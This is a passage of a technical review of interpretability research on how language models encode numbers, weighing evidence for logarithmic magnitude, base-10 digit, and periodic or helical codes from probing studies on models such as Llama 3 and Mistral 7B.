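Cacioli's study of Weber's law measures distances between activations instead of relying on a single direction. Weber's law is the finding from psychology that the smallest difference people can notice in a quantity is proportional to its size, which logarithmic spacing would explain. The study uses 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the multiples of ten from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Cacioli placed each number in five sentences, such as one stating that the number is a quantity, and averaged the five activations at each layer. He then measured the distance between the averages for all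 325 pairs of numbers.

Even spacing predicts that the distance between $a$ and $b$ grows with $|a - b|$, and logarithmic spacing predicts that it grows with $|\log a - \log b|$. Cacioli compared each prediction with the measured distances by rank correlation, across the 16 layers in the second half of the model. At the peak layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the logarithmic prediction had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, and the linear prediction had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69. When fitted directly to the distances, the logarithmic prediction had an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.88, and the linear prediction had an $R^2$ of 0.14 to 0.32.

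Logarithmic spacing also fit best at all 16 layers in Mistral 7B Instruct, with either of two distance measures. The same was true of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which Cacioli added later, though the correlations were weaker, mostly 0.79 or lower. He also fitted a power law, in which distances depend on $|a^\beta - b^\beta|$. This $\beta$, which is a different quantity from AlQuabeh and colleagues' factor, is 1 for even spacing and near 0 for logarithmic spacing. He estimated it at about 0.01.

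The distance results don't depend on Cacioli's overfitted probe, which he used only to choose a direction for his interventions. They are good evidence against even spacing as a description of the whole space, but even spacing is easy to rule out over this range. If numbers were evenly spaced, 1 and 1,000 would be about 125 times as far apart as 1 and 9, which won't hold in a model that distinguishes single digits at all well. Cacioli notes that the method can't tell a logarithm from other smooth, compressed scales. Telling whether the distances come from magnitude at all is even harder.

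### Magnitude or written form?

Cacioli addresses this worry mainly by using log magnitude and digit count together to explain the distances. Log magnitude uniquely accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance and digit count for 8% to 15%. He concludes that digit structure is real but secondary to magnitude.

The choice of numbers weakens this conclusion. Of the 26 values, 24 consist of a single nonzero digit, alone or followed by zeros (the exceptions are 15 and 150). For those 24, the base-10 logarithm equals the digit count minus one, plus the logarithm of the first digit. A representation of digit count and first digit would therefore contain all the information in a representation of magnitude.

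Digit count alone accounts for 86% of the variance in log magnitude among the 26 values. If a representation held only the digit count, its pairwise distances would have an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.60 with the linear one, so logarithmic spacing would still fit better than linear spacing in Cacioli's comparison. Cacioli used rank correlations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with his.

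The split shows that the distances reflect more than digit count, but it doesn't control for digit identity. The numbers 300, 500 and 700 all have three digits and differ only in the first. Unordered digit labels couldn't explain the result, because they would put 300 as far from 500 as from 700. However, if the model's vectors for the digits run in order from 1 to 9, then 300 lies closer to 500 than to 700 for that reason, and the effect of digit order would look like an effect of log magnitude even after the split. A fairer test would have included the first digits and the number of shared characters as rival predictors.

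Cacioli's later study of digit-count boundaries uses less round numbers. For the values 4 to 20, log distance alone reached a peak rank correlation of 0.92 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.89 in Mistral 7B Instruct. The numbers 10 to 19 share a first digit and a length, and each is a single token in Llama 3, so neither tokenization nor the first digit explains their order. This is better evidence for a graded scale than the original 26 values, although an ordered code for the units digit could still produce the same order.

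Digit count looks less secondary in another analysis from the same study. When Cacioli added a fixed extra distance for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of 10, the fit improved at every layer he counted as primary in all six models. Averaged over layers, this term explained an additional 5% of the variance in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 27% in Phi-3.5-mini.

For the values 70 to 130, which are all within a factor of two of each other, log distance alone peaked at only 0.44 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.14 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Adding an extra distance at 100 raised these to 0.68 and 0.32. An extra distance at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, made almost no difference. Logarithmic spacing thus describes the coarse layout from 1 to 1,000 much better than it describes the arrangement of numbers of similar size.

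Cacioli also planned to check for periodic structure, such as a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, but only if the smooth models explained less than 20% of the variance at most layers. They always explained far more, so he never ran the check. He takes this to mean that no sign of periodic structure was left over, but a smooth scale and a periodic pattern can coexist, so a good fit for the first is not evidence against the second. His numbers are also badly suited to finding a periodic pattern, because 16 of the 17 values from 10 upwards end in 0.

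The remaining controls in the Weber's-law study vary in strength. Restricting the analysis to single-token numbers changes almost nothing, but Llama 3 has single tokens for 25 of the 26 values, so the restriction removed only one. Another control shows that the distances depend on the number and not on the surrounding sentence, which rules out an artefact of the sentences but doesn't show which property of the number matters. Cacioli planned to repeat the analysis with numbers written as words but didn't do it. That check would have helped most, because "three hundred" and "five hundred" share neither digits nor digit count with 300 and 500.

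### Compression and frequency

There is a theoretical reason to expect logarithmic spacing, which comes from research on perception and goes by the name of efficient coding. A system with limited precision does best to spend it on the inputs that occur most often. In a simple version, the spacing $g'(n)$ around a number $n$ is proportional to the number's frequency. If frequency falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, then

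$$g'(n) \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$, the solution is $g(n) = \log n$.

Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of the integers 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found $\alpha = 0.77$. He considers this close enough to 1 for the theory to predict roughly logarithmic spacing. But at $\alpha = 0.77$, the simple version of the theory gives $g(n) \propto n^{0.23}$, in which the step from 100 to 1,000 is 2.9 times as long as the step from 1 to 10. The measured spacing is more compressed than this. Wu and colleagues derive a similar prediction for an idealized model with a single coordinate and find that real models follow it only partly.

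Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, compared nine base models trained on four documented corpora. Models had less compressed number lines when large numbers were more common in their training corpus, as the theory predicts. Models with less compressed number lines were also better at comparing numbers. This evidence is correlational, and with only four corpora, other differences between the corpora could easily explain the results.

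Frequency, rather than magnitude, might explain the spacing. The logarithm of a number's frequency falls almost linearly with the logarithm of its size, so activations arranged by frequency would look as if they were arranged by magnitude. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) returned to the same 26 numbers and measured how far each number's activations spread across the five sentences. More common numbers had more widely spread activations, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 between spread and corpus frequency. He suggests this is because common numbers occur in more varied contexts.

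To control for frequency in the Weber's-law study, Cacioli measured the distances between the activations of 26 nouns whose probabilities under the model matched those of the numbers. The distances correlated with differences in the nouns' meanings (0.41 to 0.66) but barely with differences in their frequencies (0.04 to 0.17). Frequency therefore doesn't seem to determine the distances between words in general. It might still affect numbers, which can replace one another in most sentences and have fewer differences in meaning that could outweigh it. Comparing round numbers with their neighbors would help test this, since 500 is presumably much more common than 487 but only slightly larger. Cacioli's data can't settle the question because almost all of the 26 values are round.

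## Digit-by-digit probes in base 10

A regression probe can score well with predictions that are only close, so a good score is little evidence that it recovers a number's last digits. Levy and Geva instead trained a separate probe for each digit position and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. By this measure, their probes correctly recovered about 90% of held-out numbers in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This result is the best-known evidence that language models encode numbers by their digits.

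### How the probes read 375

The method places the digits at equal intervals around a circle. In base $b$, the digit $d$ goes to the point

$$\text{circle}_b(d) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{b}\right).$$

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, and 9 is next to 0. For 375 the targets are:

| Place | Digit | Angle | Target point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | 3 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) |
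| Tens | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Units | 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) |

Each place gets its own linear map $P$, which turns an activation $h$ into a point in the plane. Least squares chooses the weights that bring these points closest to their targets:

$$\min_P \sum_i \lVert P h_i - \text{circle}_b(d_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the digit that the $i$-th training number has in that place.

To read a digit from a new activation $h$, one computes $Ph$, takes its angle $\theta$, and converts it to a digit with $\hat{d} = b\,\theta / 2\pi$. Suppose the tens probe outputs (−0.20, −0.70) for 375. This point is well inside the circle, but only its angle matters. The angle is 254°, and $254/36 = 7.06$, which rounds to 7. The angle can be off by up to 18° in either direction and still give the right digit.

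Finally, one joins the digits. If the hundreds probe gives 3 and the units probe gives 5, the reading is 375. (The numbers in the study go up to 2,000, so there is also a thousands probe, which should presumably output 0 here.)

### Results on held-out numbers

Levy and Geva gave each model every number from 1 to 2,000, with no other text, and saved the activation at the last token in every layer. For each base, they randomly chose 1,800 numbers for training and kept the other 200 for testing. The table shows how often the probes got every digit of a test number right, first averaged over layers from the third on and then at the best layer. The second column, which is not from the study, shows how many digits 1,999 has in each base.

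| Base | Digits in 1,999 | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
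| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Probes score far higher in base 10 than in any other base except base 5. With 200 test numbers, a score of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the two models' scores in base 10 are statistically indistinguishable. The best-layer scores are slightly inflated because the same 200 numbers were used both to pick the layer and to score it.

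A magnitude coordinate alone could not produce the base-10 scores. As the earlier arithmetic showed, it gives a linear classifier almost no information about the units digit. The same is true for the circular probe, because a linear map takes points on a line to points on a line. The probe also can't have achieved these scores by memorizing a value for each number, because the test numbers were new, although a new number can still contain tokens that appeared in the training numbers.

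### What the last token holds

Levy and Geva added Mistral 7B because it splits every number into digits, whereas Llama 3 8B has single tokens for numbers up to 999. Half of the numbers in the study are larger than 999, so Llama 3 8B also splits those into multiple tokens.

Llama 3 groups digits from the left. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) gives the example of 2164, which becomes 216 and 4 in Llama 3 and 2, 1, 6, 4 in Mistral. The tokenizer's splitting rule, which Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* prints in full, takes up to three digits at a time from the start of the number. The last token, where the probe reads, is therefore:

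| Number | Last token in Llama 3 8B | Last token in Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 375 | 375 | 5 |
| 1375 | 5 (after 137) | 5 (after 1, 3, 7) |

For numbers from 1000 on, the last token in Llama 3 contains only the units digit, as it does for every number in Mistral. Information about the other digits can reach that token's activations only from earlier positions.

For numbers above 999, testing on held-out numbers doesn't rule out that the probe has memorized which digits go with each token's label. If 1375 is in the test set, most of the other numbers from 1370 to 1379 are in the training set, and they all begin with the token 137. If the model only copied an arbitrary label for that token to the last position, the probe could learn from the other numbers that this label goes with 1, 3 and 7, and it would then read 1375 correctly.

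Mistral splits numbers into single-digit tokens, and the probe's training data includes all ten digits. The probe could therefore score perfectly if the activation held just a copy of each token, marked with its position. The model does have to bring the digits together at the last position, but since it receives them one by one, it would be more surprising if it did not keep them.

The strongest evidence comes from the numbers from 1 to 999 in Llama 3. The token 375 has no parts that stand for its digits. If 375 is in the test set, the probe was not trained on any activation at that token. It can succeed only if that activation has something in common with those of other numbers that have a 3, a 7 or a 5 in the same place.

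Levy and Geva report a single score for the whole range, but it implies a lower bound for single-token numbers, which make up about half of the test set. A score of 0.91 means about 18 errors in 200. Even if all 18 were on single-token numbers, the score on those numbers would be 0.82. At the best layer, it would be at least 0.92. So Llama 3 8B does encode the digits of numbers it receives as single tokens.

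*Convergent Evolution* trained small transformers on the same web text with and without various kinds of structure. When every number token was replaced by a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, the accuracy of linear probes for remainders fell to chance. This suggests that models learn information about digits from the contexts in which numbers appear.

### Are other bases a fair baseline?

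Levy and Geva treat the scores in other bases, typically below 0.2, as a natural baseline for base 10. This comparison favors base 10 over smaller bases, because a number counts as correct only if all its digits are right, and smaller bases need more digits. If a probe reads each digit correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets $0.85^{11} = 0.17$ of the numbers right in base 2 and $0.85^4 = 0.52$ in base 10. The probes for individual digits in base 2 could therefore be fairly good despite the score of 0.16.

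This doesn't explain why base 10 leads, though. Bases 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 also need four digits, and bases 13 and 14 need only three, but none of them averages above 0.12.

The low scores are also better than they look. Guessing a number between 1 and 2,000 at random succeeds 0.05% of the time, whereas the probes in base 12 get 4% to 6% right. A probe that read the leading digits perfectly and guessed the last one would get 1 in 12 right, or 8%. In each of bases 11 to 14, Llama 3 scores slightly below what such a probe would get. This may be because the probes recover a number's rough size, which largely fixes its leading digits in any base, but miss the last digit. Separate scores for each digit would settle this, but Levy and Geva give only combined scores.

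Base 5 is an unusual case. One might expect a probe to do well in it simply because 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit. For example, numbers ending in 2 or 7 in base 10 end in 2 in base 5. *Convergent Evolution* finds that linear probes can read the remainder modulo 5 from the number embeddings of many models.

The next digit is harder. If $t$ is the tens digit and $u$ the units digit in base 10, the second-to-last digit in base 5 is

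$$(2t + c) \bmod 5, \quad \text{where } c = 1 \text{ if } u \ge 5 \text{ and } c = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In base 5, the fives digit is 4 for the numbers 370 to 374 and 0 for 375 to 379. Suppose the activation is just a sum of one vector for each decimal digit. A linear map can then only add a contribution from the tens digit to one from the units digit. The least-squares fit puts all numbers with a 7 in the tens place exactly halfway between the points for 4 and 0, whatever the units digit. It would read the fives digit correctly about half of the time, so it could read the whole number correctly in base 5 no more often than that.

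The measured averages are 0.67 and 0.72, and Mistral reaches 0.98 at its best layer. Adding a magnitude coordinate proportional to $x$ would not explain these results, because $x$ is also a sum of contributions from the decimal digits. The activations therefore seem to contain something besides separate decimal digits, such as features for particular pairs of digits or for remainders modulo 25 and 125. Levy and Geva's probes read base-10 digits best, but "digit representations in base 10" is probably not a complete description of the activations.

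### Reading the whole number from one circle

In base 2,000, every number except 2,000 itself is a single digit, so one probe has to place all the numbers around one circle. It gets fewer than 1% of them right on average. Levy and Geva conclude that the model doesn't represent the value accurately enough for arithmetic, and that reading it directly generally fails.

However, the test is extremely strict. Neighbouring numbers are 0.18° apart on this circle, so the probe has to get the angle right to within 0.09°, which is 200 times as precise as a base-10 probe needs to be. If the correct number is 375, an output of 376 counts as wrong, just as 1375 does, so the score doesn't measure how close the probe came. The circle is also poorly suited to a magnitude coordinate, because it puts 1 and 1,999 almost next to each other.

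A different kind of probe does recover whole numbers. Štefánik and colleagues fitted probes that combine many sine waves of different frequencies to activations from six models in the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. On held-out numbers below 1,000, these probes identified the exact number more than 80% of the time in nearly all cases and more than 90% of the time in most. So the failure in base 2,000 is a failure of one circle, and doesn't show that the exact value can only be read digit by digit. (Waves that repeat every 10, 100 or 1,000 numbers can themselves carry information about digits, so this isn't evidence against a digit code either.)

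### Number words

Levy and Geva also applied their probes, without further training, to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% (35 of the 51 words) in layer 14.

Most of these numbers had appeared in training as numerals, so only the written form was new. Token memorization still doesn't easily explain the result, because training a probe on the token 47 doesn't expose it to the tokens of "forty-seven". The model must encode the digits of numerals and number words along similar directions in at least some layers.

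But this is a fairly easy case for a digit code. English number words mostly name the decimal digits, as "forty-seven" names four tens and seven units. The thousands and hundreds digits are always 0, so only two digits vary. And since 68.6% is the best result from any layer, it overstates how well the probes transfer in general. A breakdown by word would show whether the errors were concentrated among words like "twelve", in which the digits are less visible.

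### Do the digits lie on circles?

Since a circular probe would also succeed on a one-hot digit code, the evidence for actual circles has to come from elsewhere.

Levy and Geva also tried linear probes and found similar trends but lower accuracy. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* compares probes in more detail on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with one token per digit. The model added two three-digit numbers, and the probes predicted the first digit of its answer from the activation at the equals sign. In the last few layers, circular probes, logistic regression and a small neural network all reached about 92% accuracy. A linear regression probe, which predicts the digit as a quantity and rounds it, did poorly at every layer.

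The paper argues that the circular probe's success supports a circular encoding, since it has far fewer weights than the other successful probes. This is some evidence, but logistic regression, which assumes no circle, did just as well, and it would be expected to do so even if the model encoded digits as unordered labels. When the additions came from word problems that the model solved step by step, the circular probe levelled off at about 85% and the other two at about 92%. So the circle seems to capture most, but perhaps not all, of the information about the digit.

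Levy and Geva's other evidence comes from projecting Llama 3 8B's layer 2 activations for 0 to 999 onto the two directions of greatest variation. The numbers form two half-circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for the full range, and increase clockwise along each. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that at least the hundreds and tens digits are represented in a circle. However, on a circle of hundreds digits, the 900s would be next to the numbers below 100, whereas the ends of a half-circle are apart. A line representing magnitude would also look like a half-circle with the numbers in order if it were bent.

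Their second picture is more convincing. They averaged the layer 5 activations of all numbers with the same tens digit, and the ten averages form a circle. Averaging removes most of the effect of size, so any remaining pattern has to repeat every hundred numbers.

### Errors in sums and comparisons

Levy and Geva began by studying models' mistakes, which provide evidence without a probe. They had Llama 3 8B solve 5,000 addition problems, each with seven numbers and a total between 0 and 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit. For example, the sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833, and the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834.

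Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so these errors don't arise from writing the digits one at a time. GPT-4o, a much larger closed model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern on sums of 15 numbers. With longer numbers, it also made errors that were multiples of 1,000.

Levy and Geva argue that if the model added noisy magnitudes, its errors would cluster around the right answer in a bell curve. The actual errors count heavily against that account, but they are less informative about how the model encodes the input numbers. In the example, the units digits add up to 23, so two tens carry over. If the model lost one of those tens, it would answer 823 without having misread any digit. A model could also combine a rough estimate of the total with an exact units digit, and its errors would again be multiples of 10. But that wouldn't explain why errors of exactly 100 are common, since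 errors of 90 and 110 should occur about as often.

The second task was to say which of two numbers is larger. Levy and Geva used pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171, with roughly 4,500 pairs for each digit position.

| Differing digit | Wrong answers | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 356 | 8% |

They describe the errors as spread about equally over the places, but the differences are too large to be chance, and they make a pure magnitude account even less plausible. Llama 3 8B was wrong most often on numbers that differ in the hundreds digit. Those numbers are at least 100 apart, so a model that compared noisy magnitudes should make the fewest errors on these pairs.

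The magnitude probes of Yuchi and colleagues could not rank two numbers better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, was right on 94% of the pairs that differ only in the units digit, so its comparisons must draw on something more precise than what those probes recovered. These pairs favour a digit-based method, because the model only needs to find the one digit that differs. Pairs such as 399 and 401, which are close in value but share no digit in any place, would provide a complementary test of the magnitude account.

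### Room for a magnitude code

Levy and Geva's abstract presents the digit-wise representation "as opposed to a value representation". Their concession that the model may hold other representations as well is closer to the evidence. Four successful digit probes use at most eight directions out of 4,096, and the rest of the activation could contain almost anything, including a magnitude coordinate. (Levy and Geva also tried flipping digits inside the model, which tests whether the model uses them.)

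Cacioli found that log magnitude explains more of the distances between numbers than digit count does. His finding is compatible with theirs, even though he studied closely related models, because he measured what dominates the activations overall, and a probe can read a digit perfectly from a component that contributes very little to those distances.

Levy and Geva suggest that a model would favour digits because a digit code is more robust to noise. If an operation adds 1% noise to a magnitude of 120, the result may be 121. The same noise in a digit code is too small to turn any digit into its neighbour, so later layers can restore the exact number. This argument applies to tasks that need exact answers. An error of 1% hardly matters for judging whether a price is high or a distance is short, so both codes could be useful to a model that does both kinds of task.

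## Periodic codes and remainders

Besides digits or a magnitude, an activation can hold a number's position in several repeating cycles. For a number $x$ and a period $T$, that position is a point on a circle,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right),$$

and a periodic code is a set of such points for several periods. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the angles for 375 stand for its remainders 1, 0, 5 and 75. The number 75 has the same four remainders, so a code for numbers up to 999 also needs a longer period or a term that grows with $x$.

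The period-10 circle is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. The two kinds of code differ in the higher places:

| Circle | Angle between 30 and 39 | Angle between 39 and 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tens digit | 0° | 36° |
| Units digit, or period 10 | 36° | 36° |
| Period 100 | 32.4° | 3.6° |

The position on the tens-digit circle jumps once every ten numbers, while the position on the period-100 circle moves by 3.6° with each number.

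A periodic code therefore differs from both a set of digit labels and a magnitude line. A one-hot digit code, unlike a periodic one, puts 39 farther from 40 than from 30. The period-100 circle puts 99 next to 0, which a magnitude line does not. For the numbers 0 to 99, the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 identify every number exactly, but the best linear probe for the value has an $R^2$ of 0.62, by the same arithmetic as for digit circles. A linear classifier can read the units digit from the same code perfectly. From a magnitude coordinate, a linear probe can recover the value exactly, but a linear classifier can't reliably read the units digit.

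The long-period components still carry a number's rough size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, attribute the approximate magnitude of a model's answer to long-period components and properties such as evenness to short-period ones. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, offers a guess about why a model might use both. On the period-100 circle, 16, 17 and 18 are so close together that a little noise could confuse them, but on the period-2 circle 17 is opposite the other two.

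### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models combine circles with a line. In their account, every entry of the activation for $x$ is a weighted sum of the functions

$$B(x) = \left[x,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{T_k}\right].$$

With a single period, this is an ordinary helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) and still call it a helix. They studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly on additions of two numbers below 100.

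They found the periods 2, 5 and 10 with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. They applied it to GPT-J's activations after the first layer for 360 consecutive numbers. The peak at 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers, and they call this part of the analysis preliminary. They added the period 100 because it was strong and fits the decimal system.

Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 don't establish that there are circles. Any pattern that depends only on the units digit repeats every ten numbers, and a Fourier transform splits it into waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. A one-hot code for the units digit would produce equally strong peaks at all five. A code for the tens digit is also easy to mistake for a period-100 circle. A linear probe on a one-hot tens digit reaches an $R^2$ of 0.97 for the points on this circle, even though it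 predicts the same point for all the numbers from 30 to 39.

One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's checks is evidence for a wave over a pair of digit labels. They fitted the period-100 circle without any numbers ending in 3, then looked at where 3, 13, ..., 93 fell. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95. If the activation held only a label for the tens digit, 93 and 95 would have landed on the same point. Adding a label for the units digit would not explain the result much better, because it would shift every number ending in 3 in the same direction, whereas the direction of movement along a circle is different at 13 and at 63. They judged the positions by eye, in one layer of one model.

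They also tested whether the helix keeps the information that the model needs. They replaced the activation at the first number with the version that the fitted helix predicts, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer. For comparison they used the actual activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a ninth-degree polynomial in $x$, which can describe any smooth magnitude curve. For GPT-J, the best layer gave these increases:

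| Task | Actual activation | Principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| $x - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| $x \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| $x$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the circles account for nearly all of the helix's effect, and the smooth curve does poorly. In the division task, where 36 and 38 have the same answer, the smooth curve does exactly as well as the helix, and principal components beat both. So the helix describes what is needed for addition well but doesn't fully describe the activation. The results don't seem to come from overfitting. The helix still beat the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and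 a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect.

The linear term raises the addition score only from 6.83 to 7.21. Subhash Kantamneni, in a blog post also called *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, explains that they included it because it was unclear how a model could use waves alone to tell which of two numbers is greater. The activations support the linear term only for numbers below 100, since GPT-J's first principal component is roughly linear from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100. The model therefore seems to treat three-digit numbers differently.

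GPT-J's wrong sums fit this picture. They were most often 10 too low (45.7%) or 10 too high (27.9%). If the short periods fix the last digit and the model misreads the period-100 circle slightly, the nearest answers with the right last digit are 10 away. Digit-by-digit codes predict such errors too, so they don't help to choose between the two. (A lost carry would be another explanation, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it and rejected it.)

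Their evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is weaker, at least for the sum that the model computes. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied that model more systematically in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. For each period from 1 to 150, they trained one linear probe to predict the sine of the sum and another to predict the cosine, using the activation at the equals sign. They could reliably recover periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Period 20 is informative because a number's position on that circle depends on both its units digit and whether its tens digit is odd. A linear probe given the two digits as separate one-hot vectors could explain only 41% of the variance on that circle. The same probes, trained only on sums, also revealed circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 when the model worked out which month comes six months after August, although months repeat every twelve.

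### A probe built from waves

If a model stores exact values in waves, a linear value probe will miss most of that precision. Kadlčík and colleagues built their probe for this case. Of the four kinds they tried on number embeddings, two are regressions, for the value and for its logarithm:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \hat{y} = e^{\,w \cdot h + b} - 1.$$

These count as correct only if the output rounds to the right integer. The other two are classifiers that score all 1,000 candidates at once:

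$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{out}}\,S)^{\top}(W_{\text{in}}\,h).$$

The matrix $S$ is fixed in advance, and each column lists one integer's values on a set of sine and cosine waves. $W_{\text{out}}$ turns each column into a template with 100 entries, $W_{\text{in}}$ reduces the embedding to 100 entries, and the probe picks the integer whose template best matches the reduced embedding. Because the probe computes each template from the waves, it can predict an integer that was missing from its training data, such as 375, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. The fourth probe replaces the waves with the integer's binary digits.

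Kadlčík and colleagues split the thousand numbers into 20 groups and tested on each in turn, so each probe had to identify 50 numbers it hadn't seen in training from 1,000 candidates. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the wave probe identified every number except 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted those four embeddings to fit the probe, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the probe's errors reflected something odd about the embeddings.

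They take the wave probe's lead over the regressions to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding of a linear encoding. The lead does show that low exact accuracy in a regression probe does not mean the model is imprecise. But a regression has to recover the value to within half a unit from one direction, while the wave probe combines 100 directions, so its lead is compatible with a coarse magnitude coordinate alongside the waves. The binary probe is also a weak comparison, because its ten bits give it far fewer features for building templates.

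A fairer comparison would have used a probe with one-hot decimal digits in place of $S$. Like the wave probe, it could compute a template for a number absent from its training data, and every digit code is a sum of waves with periods that divide 1,000. Without this comparison, the wave probe's accuracy isn't evidence for smooth waves over digits.

The wave probe does badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Its embeddings presumably distinguish the numbers in some form that none of the four probes assumes. A wave probe can miss numbers encoded in another form, just as a linear probe can miss a wave code.

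### Shared structure and transfer

Štefánik and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, compared these structures across eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families in two ways. First, they measured which pairs of number embeddings are similar within each model and checked whether the same pairs are similar in the others. Agreement was consistently higher for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens, though some models, especially in the Phi family, matched less well. This is good evidence of common structure because this comparison doesn't depend on any assumption about waves.

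Second, they ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model by strength, and the top 63 were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, but with about 500 possible frequencies, chance can't explain such a match. It is less clear which code the models use, because the strongest frequencies in a pure magnitude line are always the lowest ones. Models that encoded only magnitude would therefore also agree perfectly, as would models with the same one-hot digits.

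For activations inside the models, they designed a stricter probe. Each of its features follows a single sine wave, and training sets the wave's amplitude $a_k$, phase $\phi_k$ and frequency $f_k$. The score for a candidate $y$ is

$$\sum_k a_k \sin(\phi_k + f_k\,y)\,(W_{\text{in}} h)_k.$$

In Kadlčík and colleagues' probe, $W_{\text{out}}$ can mix many waves into each feature, which makes it easier to fit patterns that aren't sinusoidal. The stricter version still identifies over 90% of held-out numbers in most cases.

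These probes also transfer to some new kinds of text and to other layers. Štefánik and colleagues trained them on numbers in about 700,000 passages from recipes, medical codes, legal dates and word problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, such probes also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, whereas probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. Most number probes have been trained only on templates, so they may also do poorly on ordinary text. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. Across six models, probes trained on all layers but one came close to 100% accuracy on the missing layer if it was an intermediate one.

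Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so information about the number can persist from one layer to the next. The researchers give this as the main reason for the transfer between layers.

They also show that the choice of tool can produce a false negative. TunedLens, a general-purpose method, translates an intermediate activation into the token that the model would predict from it. For numbers that span several tokens, it recovered the second-to-last number token from the last one only about half the time, while the wave probe succeeded 99% of the time. But on days and months, the wave probe always missed the first item in the list. When the researchers reversed the list, it missed Sunday and December instead of Monday and January, so the error came from the probe.

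### Spikes without readable remainders

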